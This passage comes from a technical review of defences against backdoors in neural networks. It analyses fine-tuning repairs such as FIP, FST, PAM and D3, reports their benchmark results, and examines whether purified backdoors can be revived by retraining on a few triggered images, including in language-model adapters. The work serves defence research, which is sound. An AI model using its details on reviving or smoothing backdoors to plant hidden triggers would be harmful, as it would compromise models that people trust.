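The sharpness penalty on $\text{Tr}(F)$ contributes much less than its place in the theory would suggest. Tuning the singular values on clean images without it already lowers ASR by 95 points. Adding the penalty lowers ASR by three more points, which matters because it cuts the remaining ASR by two thirds.

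One reason may be that the penalty, $\text{Tr}(F)$, is already small on the clean tuning set when tuning starts, however sharp the loss is on triggered images. Zhu and colleagues found that a backdoored model has very small gradients on clean images, and $\text{Tr}(F)$ is the average squared length of these gradients.

### Gaps in the theory

The inequality $\lambda_{\max}(H) \le \text{Tr}(H)$ is guaranteed only if no eigenvalue is negative. For example, if the eigenvalues are 10, −4 and −3, the trace is 3 but the largest eigenvalue is 10. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives this cancellation between positive and negative eigenvalues as a reason to avoid the trace as a measure of curvature. The inequality holds at a true minimum, where no eigenvalue can be negative, but a network in the middle of fine-tuning is usually not at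 one. In Karim and colleagues' measurements, the trace does exceed the largest eigenvalue, by a factor of about 11 for the BadNets model.

Replacing $\text{Tr}(H)$ with $\text{Tr}(F)$ is harder to justify. The Fisher matrix equals the average Hessian if the labels in the formula are drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. FIP uses the actual labels of the tuning images, so the two can differ greatly. For example, if a classifier with a single weight $\theta$ gives the correct class a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the Hessian is $p(1-p)$, but the Fisher value with the correct label is $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.95$ these are 0.0475 and 0.0025, a factor of 19 apart. This factor grows as the network becomes more confident, and a backdoored model is usually very confident on clean images.

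$\text{Tr}(F)$ isn't a reliable upper bound on sharpness, but it is still reasonable to penalise because it measures how large the gradients on clean examples are.

Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why backdoored models should be sharper. It uses a constant $K$ that limits how fast the gradient can change:

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le K\, \|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| \quad \text{for all } \theta_1, \theta_2$$

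No eigenvalue of the Hessian can then exceed $K$. They argue that the smallest valid $K$ is larger for triggered images with true labels than for clean images. A small change to a few backdoor weights can make the network ignore the trigger, so the gradient on triggered images changes abruptly. The upper limit on the sharpness of the loss is therefore higher for the backdoored model.

A higher limit on curvature does not prove a sharper minimum, because the limit covers all possible weights and the claim concerns only the weights where training stopped. For example, one loss could have a limit of 100 and a curvature of 5 at its minimum, while another has a limit of 10 and a curvature of 8. The crucial step, that the limit is higher for triggered images, also rests on a verbal argument about how networks memorise triggers. The case for FIP therefore has to come from its experiments, and Karim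 and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that it removes a backdoor.

### Results on image classification

The paper compares FIP with 11 other defences on four datasets. The table gives the average drop in ASR and in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for FIP and for FT-SAM, which has the second-largest drop in ASR on all four.

| Dataset | Network | Attacks | FT-SAM: ASR / ACC drop | FIP: ASR / ACC drop |
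|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 14 | 94.29 / 4.53 | 95.86 / 2.28 |
| GTSRB | WRN-16-1 | 11 | 96.07 / 3.58 | 97.51 / 1.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 9 | 93.91 / 5.85 | 96.10 / 3.08 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 11 | 94.80 / 4.24 | 95.44 / 2.40 |

(Their text swaps FIP's two CIFAR-10 figures and reports a 2.28% drop in ASR and a 95.86% drop in accuracy.)

FIP's advantage is mostly in clean accuracy, where it loses about half as much as FT-SAM. Its ASR is only 0.6 to 2.2 points lower. FT-SAM loses far more accuracy here than in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so some of the gap may come from how each group ran FT-SAM.

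Other defences do slightly better than FIP against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM leaves a lower ASR than FIP for SIG, LC and SSBA, and the neuron-locating defence RNP does better still on SIG, at 0.51% against 0.92%. On ImageNet, FT-SAM leaves an ASR of 1.18% for BadNets, compared with 1.61% for FIP.

The composite attack (CBA), which builds its trigger from ordinary image features, is the hardest for all the defences on CIFAR-10. FIP lowers its ASR from 93.20% to 14.60%, the best result in the comparison, but the attack still succeeds about one time in seven. A repair can't suppress such a trigger without affecting features that clean images need.

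Karim and colleagues also measured robust accuracy (R-ACC), which they call the label correction rate. Averaged over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, models treated with FIP classify 79.4% of triggered images correctly, compared with 78.2% for FT-SAM and 76.0% for plain fine-tuning. Against SIG, FIP reaches only 55.18%, although ASR is below 1%, so over 40% of the triggered images are assigned to a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target.

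Plain fine-tuning does surprisingly well in these experiments, leaving a mean ASR of 6.0% on seven of the CIFAR-10 attacks, against about 1.7% for FIP. Most of these attacks use a poisoning rate of 10%, and Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning works at that rate and above. The tests on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet use 5%. There are no FIP results at rates of 1% and below, where fine-tuning fails most often, so it is unclear whether FIP would match FST there.

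FIP remains effective when half the training data is poisoned, leaving an ASR of at most 4.66% for BadNets, Blended and Trojan. The BadNets model has 82.32% accuracy after FIP, compared with 69.81% after FT-SAM. FIP also works on VGG-16, EfficientNet and a small vision transformer, which uses attention in place of convolutions. On these networks, ASR is at most 3.63% and accuracy falls by up to 2.3 percentage points.

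Against BadNets, FIP reduced ASR to 7.38% and kept 83.82% accuracy with only ten tuning images, one per class. FT-SAM reached 10.46% ASR and 74.10% accuracy with the same images, and ANP left the backdoor mostly working.

All these comparisons warrant caution, because the 2023 and 2024 papers share figures that ought to differ. NGF changes only the last layer, while Fast FIP changes singular values throughout the network. Yet the ASRs after NGF and after FIP are identical to two decimal places for BadNets, Blended, and both versions of Trojan and Input-Aware. The Hessian measurements after repair are also identical for all four attacks that both papers cover.

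Some baseline results are also attributed to different methods in the two papers. The NGF paper reports an ASR of 2.13% with 88.93% accuracy on Blended for Adversarial Weight Masking, while the FIP paper reports the same figures for FT-SAM. Karim and colleagues don't explain the overlap. Until another group repeats the experiments, FIP's small lead over FT-SAM is weak evidence that it is the better method.

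### Other kinds of data

FIP has been tested more widely than most tuning defences. The next table gives ASR / accuracy in per cent for tasks other than ordinary image classification.

| Task | Dataset or attack | No defence | FIP | FT-SAM | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects per image | VOC07 | 86.4 / 92.5 | 16.1 / 89.4 | 17.9 / 87.6 | 19.3 / 86.8 |
| | VOC12 | 84.8 / 91.9 | 13.8 / 88.6 | 15.2 / 85.7 | 14.6 / 87.1 |
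| | MS-COCO | 85.6 / 88.0 | 15.0 / 85.2 | 14.3 / 83.8 | 16.2 / 84.4 |
| Actions in video | UCF-101 | 81.3 / 75.6 | 12.1 / 72.4 | 14.7 / 71.3 | 15.9 / 71.6 |
| | HMDB-51 | 80.2 / 45.0 | 9.0 / 40.6 | 10.4 / 38.8 | 10.8 / 41.7 |
| 3D point clouds | PointBA-I | 98.6 / 89.1 | 9.6 / 85.7 | 8.1 / 84.0 | 8.8 / 84.5 |
| | PointBA-O | 94.7 / 89.8 | 7.5 / 85.3 | 9.4 / 83.8 | 8.2 / 85.0 |
| | PointCBA | 66.0 / 88.7 | 19.4 / 86.1 | 18.6 / 84.6 | 20.3 / 84.7 |
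| | 3DPC-BA | 93.8 / 91.2 | 12.6 / 87.7 | 13.9 / 85.7 | 13.1 / 86.3 |

The first three rows use object-detection datasets. Karim and colleagues list the task as object detection, but the network only names the objects in a picture and does not locate them. Accuracy in these rows is mean average precision, a standard score for such predictions. The trigger is a particular combination of objects in the same picture, such as a person, a car and a truck, and the attacker changes only the labels, not the pixels.

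A point cloud represents an object as a set of points in space, and the attacks on it rotate the object or add a few points.

FIP has the lowest ASR in six of the nine rows and the best accuracy in eight. FT-SAM has a lower ASR on MS-COCO and against two of the point-cloud attacks, and RNP keeps more accuracy on HMDB-51. ASR remains much higher with all the methods than it does on CIFAR-10. On the three object datasets, plain fine-tuning already reduces ASR to between 17% and 20%, and FIP's use of penalties and singular values lowers it by only another two to five points.

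The last task is English-to-German translation, with rare letter groups such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers. When a sentence contains one of them, the backdoored model produces an unrelated text chosen by the attacker. Karim and colleagues score the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference. On triggered sentences, where the attacker's text is the reference, FIP reduced the score from 99.2 to 3.0, while RNP reduced it to 5.2 and FT-SAM to 6.1. On clean sentences, FIP reduced the score only from 27.0 to 26.6. Adversarial Weight Masking scored slightly better on clean sentences, at 26.8, but worse on triggered ones, at 8.5.

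They report no counterpart of R-ACC for translation, so it is unclear how often the repaired model translates triggered sentences correctly. They also gave the defender an unusually large clean tuning set, 10% of the data.

### Speed, and an attacker who smooths the backdoor

On one graphics card, Fast FIP repaired a CIFAR-10 model in 20.8 seconds on average, plus 3.6 seconds for the singular value decomposition. FT-SAM took nearly five times as long, but some of that gap arises because Karim and colleagues ran FT-SAM for 100 epochs and FIP for 50. With equal epochs, Fast FIP would be closer to two and a half times as fast. Tuning every weight with FIP takes 91.7 seconds, about as long as FT-SAM. Tuning only singular values cuts 819,200 numbers to 256, but it reduces the time by a much smaller factor because the program still has to pass every image forwards and backwards through the whole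 network.

Karim and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about FIP and adds a sharpness penalty while planting a BadNets backdoor. As the penalty grew, ASR before repair fell from 100% to 76.04%. This supports their view that smoothness and backdoors conflict, at least for this attack.

But the smoother backdoors were harder to remove. When the attack used no penalty, FIP left an ASR of 1.86% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. With the strongest penalty, it left an ASR of 6.95% and lowered accuracy by almost six points. This agrees with what Pham and colleagues found for backdoors planted with SAM.

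## 2024 onwards: whether the backdoor is gone or dormant

The experiments so far measure attack success rate right after a repair, when the weights may still encode most of the backdoor. In 2024, one team tested for this by retraining purified models on a few triggered images, and another by comparing the activations of purified and backdoored models.

### The retuning test

Min and colleagues, who developed FST, retrained purified models for five epochs on a small set of images. A few carried the trigger and the target label, and the rest were clean, to preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the set had 1,000 images, of which 5 were triggered for BadNets, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA and 2 for LC.

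The table gives ASR before / after retuning, in per cent, for ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 | 0.72 / 2.73 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 | 1.34 / 2.22 |
| ANP | 4.24 / 100 | 0.30 / 54.93 | 0.44 / 82.74 | 0.92 / 97.92 | 1.48 / 83.90 |
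| I-BAU | 1.61 / 100 | 5.77 / 100 | 1.63 / 93.99 | 2.49 / 99.29 | 2.88 / 98.32 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 | 3.02 / 87.26 |
| FST | 0.78 / 100 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 | 0.66 / 93.94 |

FST has the lowest ASR of the four defences before retuning and the second highest afterwards. Min and colleagues report that, across all their settings, ASR recovers by about 85% for FST and 82% for ANP. ANP, which locates backdoor neurons, is therefore about as vulnerable as the tuning defences.

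Backdoors recover less uniformly on larger networks. After FT-SAM on DenseNet-161, retuning raised the attack success rate of the LC backdoor to only 12.23%, while that of BadNets returned to 100%.

### What the two controls rule out

The first two rows of the table are controls. The never-backdoored model shows that retuning is too brief to teach a network the backdoor from scratch, so a purified model that reaches 100% after the same retuning must be reusing something from its original training.

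This holds only while the number of triggered images is very small. Min and colleagues note that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise the ASR of a clean model too, so they had to choose the number separately for each attack.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found a similarly narrow margin in language models. They retrained purified adapters, small sets of added weights that customise a model, on five triggered examples. After one epoch, most of the adapters had an ASR between 91.7% and 100%, compared with 0% for the clean base model. After two epochs, the base model had also reached 100%, so a test of that length would have found no difference between a purified model and a clean one.

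For the second control, Min and colleagues used the real trigger to repair the backdoored model. They added the trigger to 10% of the clean tuning images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned for 20 epochs. A real defender can't do this, but the result rules out another explanation, that any network that once had a backdoor will relearn it quickly, however it was repaired.

This second control involves more than removal, because the network has also learned to give correct answers despite the trigger. Retuning therefore has to overcome that training as well as rebuild the backdoor. On Blended, its ASR after retuning was lower than that of the network that never had a backdoor.

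Fu and Gao also observed more resistance to retuning than a clean model shows. After two epochs of retuning, an adapter trained only on harmless data had an ASR of 41.7%, while the base model had reached 100%. Randomly rotating the adapter's weights, which left their overall size unchanged, raised the two-epoch ASR to 100%, so the resistance came from what the adapter had learned. A low ASR after retuning can therefore mean either that the backdoor is gone or that other training is suppressing it.

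### Walking from one model to the other

To find out why repair with the real trigger lasts, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, a way of comparing two networks of the same shape by mixing their weights:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

$W_0$ holds the weights of the backdoored model and $W_1$ those of the purified one. If a weight is 2 in $W_0$ and 1 in $W_1$, its interpolated value is 1.8 at $t = 0.2$. Each value of $t$ gives a complete network, and the researchers measured its ASR on triggered test images.

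For the model repaired with the real trigger, ASR stays at or below 2% halfway along the line and rises only when more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. For the models repaired by ordinary defences, ASR rises above 20% at some point in the half nearer the backdoored model. Min and colleagues conclude that these defences disable the trigger but stop too early, leaving the weights close to ones where it still works, so a few retuning steps can restore the backdoor.

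They also say that backdoored and purified models lie in separate "basins" of the loss, divided by a barrier. This point is weaker, because whenever a repair has worked, ASR is high at the backdoored end of the line and low at the purified end, so it has to change somewhere in between. The useful information is where it changes. Min and colleagues found almost no rise in error on clean images anywhere along the line.

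The curves also can't show whether a repair does well because it moved the weights further or because it moved them in a better direction, since $t$ is a fraction of each model's own distance from the backdoored weights.

Earlier work supports using such lines to study what networks rely on. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes networks trained on images with an added cue, such as a box, that revealed the class, then fine-tuned on images without the cue. When the learning rate was large enough, the loss rose along the line between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the two responded differently when the cue or the picture was altered. If the loss does not rise along this line, fine-tuning may well have left the old mechanism in place.

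### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the backdoor inside the network without retraining it. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) takes three steps to compute:

1. They use trigger-activated change (TAC) to pick out the backdoor-related neurons in each layer of the backdoored model.
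2. They feed triggered images to the backdoored model, the purified model and a clean model, and record the activations of those same neurons. They then compare the activations using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two networks represent the images in essentially the same way.
3. They rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, and average over the layers.

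Write $S_l(P,B)$ for the similarity between the purified and backdoored models in layer $l$, and $S_l(C,B)$ for that between the clean and backdoored models. With $N$ layers, the coefficient is

$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_l(P,B) - S_l(C,B)}{1 - S_l(C,B)}$$

If the purified model has a similarity of 0.8 in some layer and the clean model 0.6, that layer contributes $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. The coefficient subtracts the clean model's similarity because even a clean network processes the images somewhat like the backdoored one. Computing it requires the trigger and a clean model, so it is a tool for researchers rather than defenders.

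Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high in models whose ASR was close to zero, and concluded that the backdoors were dormant. It was notably high after FST and relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. They suggest that FST blocks the backdoor mainly at the final layer, which it resets. If so, the feature extractor still responds to the trigger much as before, even though FST's penalty on the classifier is meant to make the features change.

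The coefficient and the retuning test don't always agree. Zhu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on BI-BAU, applied both to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They passed the coefficient through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-\rho})$, to keep it between 0 and 1. These are the most striking cases:

| Defence | Attack | BEC after the sigmoid | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | BadNets | 0.617 | 3.6% |
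| ANP | WaNet | 0.585 | 6.9% |
| SAU | BadNets | 0.173 | 96.9% |
| SAU | WaNet | 0.177 | 96.1% |

BI-BAU treats coefficients near zero after the sigmoid as the sign of a thorough repair. But a clean model has a coefficient of 0 before the sigmoid, which becomes 0.5, and a backdoored model scores 0.73. SAU's 0.173 corresponds to about −1.6 before the sigmoid, so its activations resemble the backdoored model's even less than a clean model's do. Brief retraining still brought two backdoors back. ANP left the activations roughly halfway between clean and backdoored, yet the same two backdoors hardly returned.

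This may be because the coefficient covers only the neurons with high TAC in the original backdoored model, while retuning can change any weight in the network. Whatever the reason, a low coefficient is poor evidence that a backdoor won't return.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to push a model further from the backdoored weights than ordinary fine-tuning does. At each update, the program takes a short step from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored weights $W_0$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$:

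$$\tilde{W} = W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L(\tilde{W})$$

Here $\rho$ is the length of the step back and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a network has two weights, with $W_0 = (1, 1)$, $W = (4, 5)$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The difference $W_0 - W$ is $(-3, -4)$, which has length 5, so $\tilde{W} = (3.7,\ 4.6)$. If the gradient at $\tilde{W}$ is $(-1, -2)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the new weights are $(4.1,\ 5.2)$.

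The backdoor is stronger at $\tilde{W}$ than at $W$, so the loss on triggered images with correct labels is usually higher there, and the gradient is larger. Fine-tuning can therefore continue after the loss at $W$ has become small. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at a shifted point, but it needs an extra gradient to find the worst direction. PAM needs only one gradient per update because its direction is already known.

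Computing the loss $L$ requires triggered images or similar substitutes, and the defender has no triggered images. PAM gets substitutes from BTI-DBF, an existing defence that separates out the features needed for clean classification and then trains a generator to imitate the trigger. PAM fine-tunes on these substitutes, with their correct labels, together with the clean tuning set.

Training on imitations of the trigger isn't enough to make a repair last. BTI-DBF also does this, but its mean ASR after retuning was about 92% in the setting of the first table. PAM's was 4.55%, compared with 2.22% for repair with the real trigger. Before retuning, PAM's mean ASR was 2.24% and its clean accuracy was 92.68%, about two percentage points below that of the backdoored models.

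The next table compares PAM with repair using the real trigger in the other settings. The poisoning rate is 5% unless stated otherwise, and all figures are mean percentages.

| Setting | ASR after retuning, real trigger | ASR after retuning, PAM | ACC, no defence | ACC, PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoning | 3.02 | 3.73 | 92.03 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.25 | 4.97 | 94.14 | 92.38 |
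| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 2.18 | 4.52 | 89.60 | 87.76 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 78.83 | 75.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 7.48 | 73.10 | 68.23 |

PAM is close to the ideal repair on all but Tiny ImageNet, where it also lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points. However, Min and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and LC, and a real defender doesn't know which attack was used. They suggest choosing the largest reduction in risk that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed level, and report that results change little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3.

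The BI-BAU paper retests PAM on ten attacks and reports much worse results. Mean ASR was 12.86% after the repair and 45.18% after retuning, which is still better than ANP (51.35%), BTI-DBF (68.33%) or SAU (77.73%). PAM did well on SSBA (1.90%) but badly on SIG (69.62%), Adaptive-Blend (72.50%), the clean-label attack Narcissus (72.66%) and Refool (82.50%), which uses reflections as its trigger.

The BI-BAU paper attributes these poor results to the reconstructed triggers, because BTI-DBF has trouble imitating a trigger when the backdoor and the ordinary task share features. This explanation fits the four attacks but not BadNets, which uses a simple patch. For BadNets, PAM's ASR after retuning was 58.10% in this retest, compared with 3.90% in the original test.

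The two teams also report different results for ANP on BadNets after retuning: 100% in the first paper and 3.60% in the second. ANP lowered clean accuracy by about 0.3 points in the first test and almost four in the second, so heavier pruning in the second may have removed more of the backdoor. A retuning score evidently depends a good deal on how each team sets up the defence.

Even repair with the real trigger failed against one attack, Refool, in the retest. Its mean ASR after retuning was 10.04%, but its ASR on Refool was 70.80%. Either the repair was incomplete or retuning can introduce this backdoor into almost any network. The published results don't include the Refool score of a never-backdoored model, which would distinguish between these explanations.

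### D3: maximising the distance

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) fine-tuned four backdoored models on all the clean data available to them. They then moved each model's weights along the straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones, up to twice the distance between the two.

Moving from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones lowered the loss on clean images, but the backdoor kept working for every attack except BadNets. Moving further in the same direction sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR) and barely harmed clean performance, so fine-tuning had changed the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

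Their explanation assumes that the old weights, $\theta_0$, are at a minimum of the backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$, the loss on triggered images with the target label. The gradient there is zero, so for fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and a point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)^{\top} H\, (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$$

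where $H$ is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. Going twice as far makes the rise about four times as large. But at a minimum, $H$ can have eigenvalues of zero, and in those directions the model could travel a long way without losing the backdoor. Distance helps only if the direction is right.

Their method, D3, looks for weights as far as possible from the backdoored ones that still classify clean images well:

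$$\max_\theta\; d(\theta, \theta_0) \qquad \text{subject to } L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

Wei and colleagues had to change this in three ways to make it practical. Moving every weight far away would overfit the small tuning set, so they measure the distance only on the linear layers at the end of the network. A network could also gain distance by just scaling those weights up, which wouldn't change its answers, so they hold the norm fixed. And because a strict limit on the loss is hard to enforce, they replace it with a penalty:

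$$\min_\theta\; -d(\theta_s, \theta_{0,s}) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \epsilon\big)$$

The subscript $s$ marks the selected layers. The main experiments use $\lambda = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a loss equivalent to a probability of about 0.90 for the correct class. If the clean loss is 0.08, the penalty is zero and the program only increases the distance. If the clean loss is 0.3, the penalty is $10 \times 0.2 = 2$, and the program also acts to restore accuracy.

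The feature extractor gets a gradient only in the second case, because the distance doesn't depend on its weights. D3 therefore moves the classifier until performance on clean images starts to drop, which forces the extractor to adapt.

This makes D3 very similar to FST, whose penalty also moves the classifier away from its old weights. The main difference is that FST always tries to reduce the clean loss, while D3 ignores it below the threshold. Song and colleagues also measured the distance on the final layer alone in their tests of D3.

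On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning, D3 reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.22%, compared with 11.61% for FT-SAM and 1.57% for SAU. At a 1% poisoning rate, D3 reduced the success rates of BadNets, Blended and LF to at most 1.28%. Replacing the real clean images with 2,500 computer-generated ones made little difference on the three attacks tested.

Wei and colleagues also tested D3 against attackers who plant the backdoor with SAM to make it harder to remove. Against the strongest version of this attack on Blended, FT-SAM left an ASR of 91.93%, while D3 left 2.74%.

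These figures all describe the model right after the repair. FST also had a very low ASR at that point, but its backdoors later came back almost completely. D3 pushes the same layer in nearly the same way, so it may well have the same weakness.

### Choosing which weights to move

BI-BAU uses the Fisher information matrix to decide which weights should move away. It holds the weights that matter for clean images near their old values, as FIP does. A second term does the reverse for the perturbed images that imitate the trigger:

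$$\frac{1}{1 + (\theta_0 - \theta)^{\top} F_u\, (\theta_0 - \theta)}$$

$F_u$ is the Fisher matrix of the backdoored model on those perturbed images. The term is 1 at the old weights and falls only as the weights move in directions that affect the model's predictions on those images.

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on four attacks. Ordinary adversarial training left a mean ASR of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retuning. With the distance term above and an extra constraint on the perturbations, ASR after retuning was only 6.82%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.12% to 80.82%. Adding the terms that protect clean performance brought accuracy back to 84.16%, with an ASR of 5.50%. The experiment doesn't separate the distance term from the constraint on the perturbations, so either could account for most of the gain.

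Across all ten attacks, the version of BI-BAU that doesn't need the target class had a mean ASR of 12.48% after retuning, close to the 10.04% for repair with the real trigger. SIG had the highest ASR, at 33.77%. Mean clean accuracy fell from 90.32% to 84.18%.

Clean accuracy falls much more when the attacker trains triggered images to have the same features as the target class. In two such tests, BI-BAU kept the attack success rate below 9% after retuning, but clean accuracy dropped from about 92% to 75%.

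### When the attacker can't retrain the model

Min and colleagues acknowledge that the retuning test assumes an attacker who can change the purified model's weights, which is rarely realistic. Someone with that access could also plant a new backdoor.

The more plausible danger is that a user repairs a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on data from untrusted sources. An attacker would need to add only a few triggered images to that data to restore the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% to 1% of the fine-tuning images was enough.

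But the attacker doesn't gain much from the old backdoor in this case. For BadNets, five triggered images revive the backdoor in a purified model, and ten have a marked effect on a clean one. A user who trains on untrusted data needs to screen that data whether or not the model once had a backdoor.

Repair may leave the attacker a bigger advantage in larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR in a seven-billion-parameter model repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP. ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the method the paper proposes. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never backdoored, so it doesn't show how much the old backdoor helped the attacker.

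Slightly altered triggers can work again on purified models, even when the attacker can't change the weights. But Zhu and colleagues found that, for attackers limited to queries, these triggers succeeded 53.4% of the time on purified models and 41.4% on clean ones, so most of that success would be possible without any leftover backdoor.

For a user who deploys a purified model and never trains it again, ASR right after the repair is still the most relevant measure of the original attack. Min and colleagues always included triggered images when retuning, so their results don't show that further training on clean data would reactivate a dormant backdoor.

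## 2024 onwards: comparison with neuron-locating defences, and the costs

Researchers developed tuning defences because they doubted that a defender could find the backdoor's neurons using only clean images. Others kept trying to locate those neurons, and some of their newer methods also end with fine-tuning, so the two approaches now overlap. Published comparisons disagree about which works better, partly because each team runs competing methods differently.

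### What each approach assumes

A neuron-locating defence works only if the backdoor sits in neurons that the network can do without. A tuning defence requires less, only that some change to the weights breaks the backdoor, preserves accuracy and can be reached by training on clean images. Such a change can adjust neurons that serve both clean and triggered images instead of removing them. Both conditions can fail. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, describe an attack whose backdoor is spread widely through the network and withstood both neuron pruning and FST.

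Neuron-locating defences also tend to depend more on the network's architecture than fine-tuning defences do. ANP's published code puts its masks on batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the channels of a convolutional network, so Min and colleagues couldn't run it directly on their Swin Transformer. Their Tiny ImageNet comparison therefore has no ANP results. FT-SAM and SAU need only gradients, which any ordinary neural network provides. FST also needs a final linear classifier.

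Both approaches have settings that the defender must choose without access to the trigger. For ANP, Min and colleagues tried pruning thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported results that combined a low attack success rate (ASR) with good accuracy. A real defender can't measure ASR, so these scores are closer to a best case.

FST's penalty strength $\alpha$ seems easier to set on CIFAR-10, but a good value there may not suit other networks. Against BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 brought ASR below 5%, and raising it further reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points. FST's main CIFAR-10 tests used 0.2, while its tests on Swin networks used 0.001, a value 200 times smaller.

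The approaches differ most in what the defender learns. A neuron-locating defence produces a list of suspect neurons, and some also identify the likely target class. A tuning defence produces only a repaired network. The defender can check the network's clean accuracy but gets no evidence that it ever had a backdoor.

Lost accuracy matters because many users will repair a network that never had a backdoor. In tests of FIP, a clean CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 95.21% to 94.10% after FIP, 93.80% after FT-SAM, 93.16% after RNP and 92.28% after ANP. On ImageNet, FT-SAM lowered a clean network's accuracy from 77.06% to 71.63%, the largest loss of the four defences.

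### RNP and TSBD: unlearning clean images to expose the backdoor

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), published in 2023, first trains the network to misclassify clean images by raising the loss instead of lowering it. In Song and colleagues' version, this stage lasted up to 20 epochs, with an early stop tied to a clean accuracy of 20%.

A 20-epoch recovery stage then learns a mask for each neuron so that the network classifies the clean images correctly again. When the network can no longer classify clean images, backdoor neurons should cause many of its wrong answers, so recovery should lower their mask values. The defender then prunes the neurons with the lowest values and must choose the threshold, as with ANP.

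TSBD, from 2024, also begins by unlearning clean images, but it measures how much each neuron's weights change. The TSBD paper found that neurons whose weights change most while a network unlearns clean images also tend to change most while it unlearns triggered ones. The defender can therefore use clean data alone to estimate which neurons would change most when unlearning triggered images. TSBD resets the suspect weights, then fine-tunes the network while restraining unusually active neurons.

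### Reconstructing trigger-activated changes

Iwahana and colleagues argue that RNP and TSBD still identify too few of the neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC). Their method estimates TAC only in the last feature layer, which combines the effects of all earlier layers. It assumes that the trigger changes the features by roughly the minimum needed to produce the target class.

Write $\phi(x_i)$ for the features of clean image $x_i$ and $w_j$ for the classifier's weights for class $j$. For every class $k$, the program finds the shortest vector $s_k$ that, when added to the features of any clean image, makes the network choose class $k$:

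$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^{\top}\big(\phi(x_i) + s_k\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j \neq k$$

The condition requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this gives 22,500 inequalities for each $k$. But $s_k is the same for all images, so for each other class $j$ only the image that is hardest to move matters. That leaves nine inequalities, and a standard solver can find the exact answer.

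Suppose there are two classes and two features, with $w_k - w_j = (3, 4)$. If class $k$ trails by 5 on one image and by 10 on another, $s_k$ must satisfy $(3, 4) \cdot s_k \ge 10$ to cover the larger gap. The shortest vector that meets this requirement is $s_k = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, which has length 2.

A solution is guaranteed to exist if the number of classes minus one is smaller than the number of features and the rows of weight differences are independent. ResNet-18 has 512 features, enough for Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. The guarantee would not cover the same network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

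The next step is to find the target class. A backdoor brings the target class's decision boundary closer to the clean images, so its vector should be unusually short. The program standardises the lengths:

$$z_k = \frac{\|s_k\|_2 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

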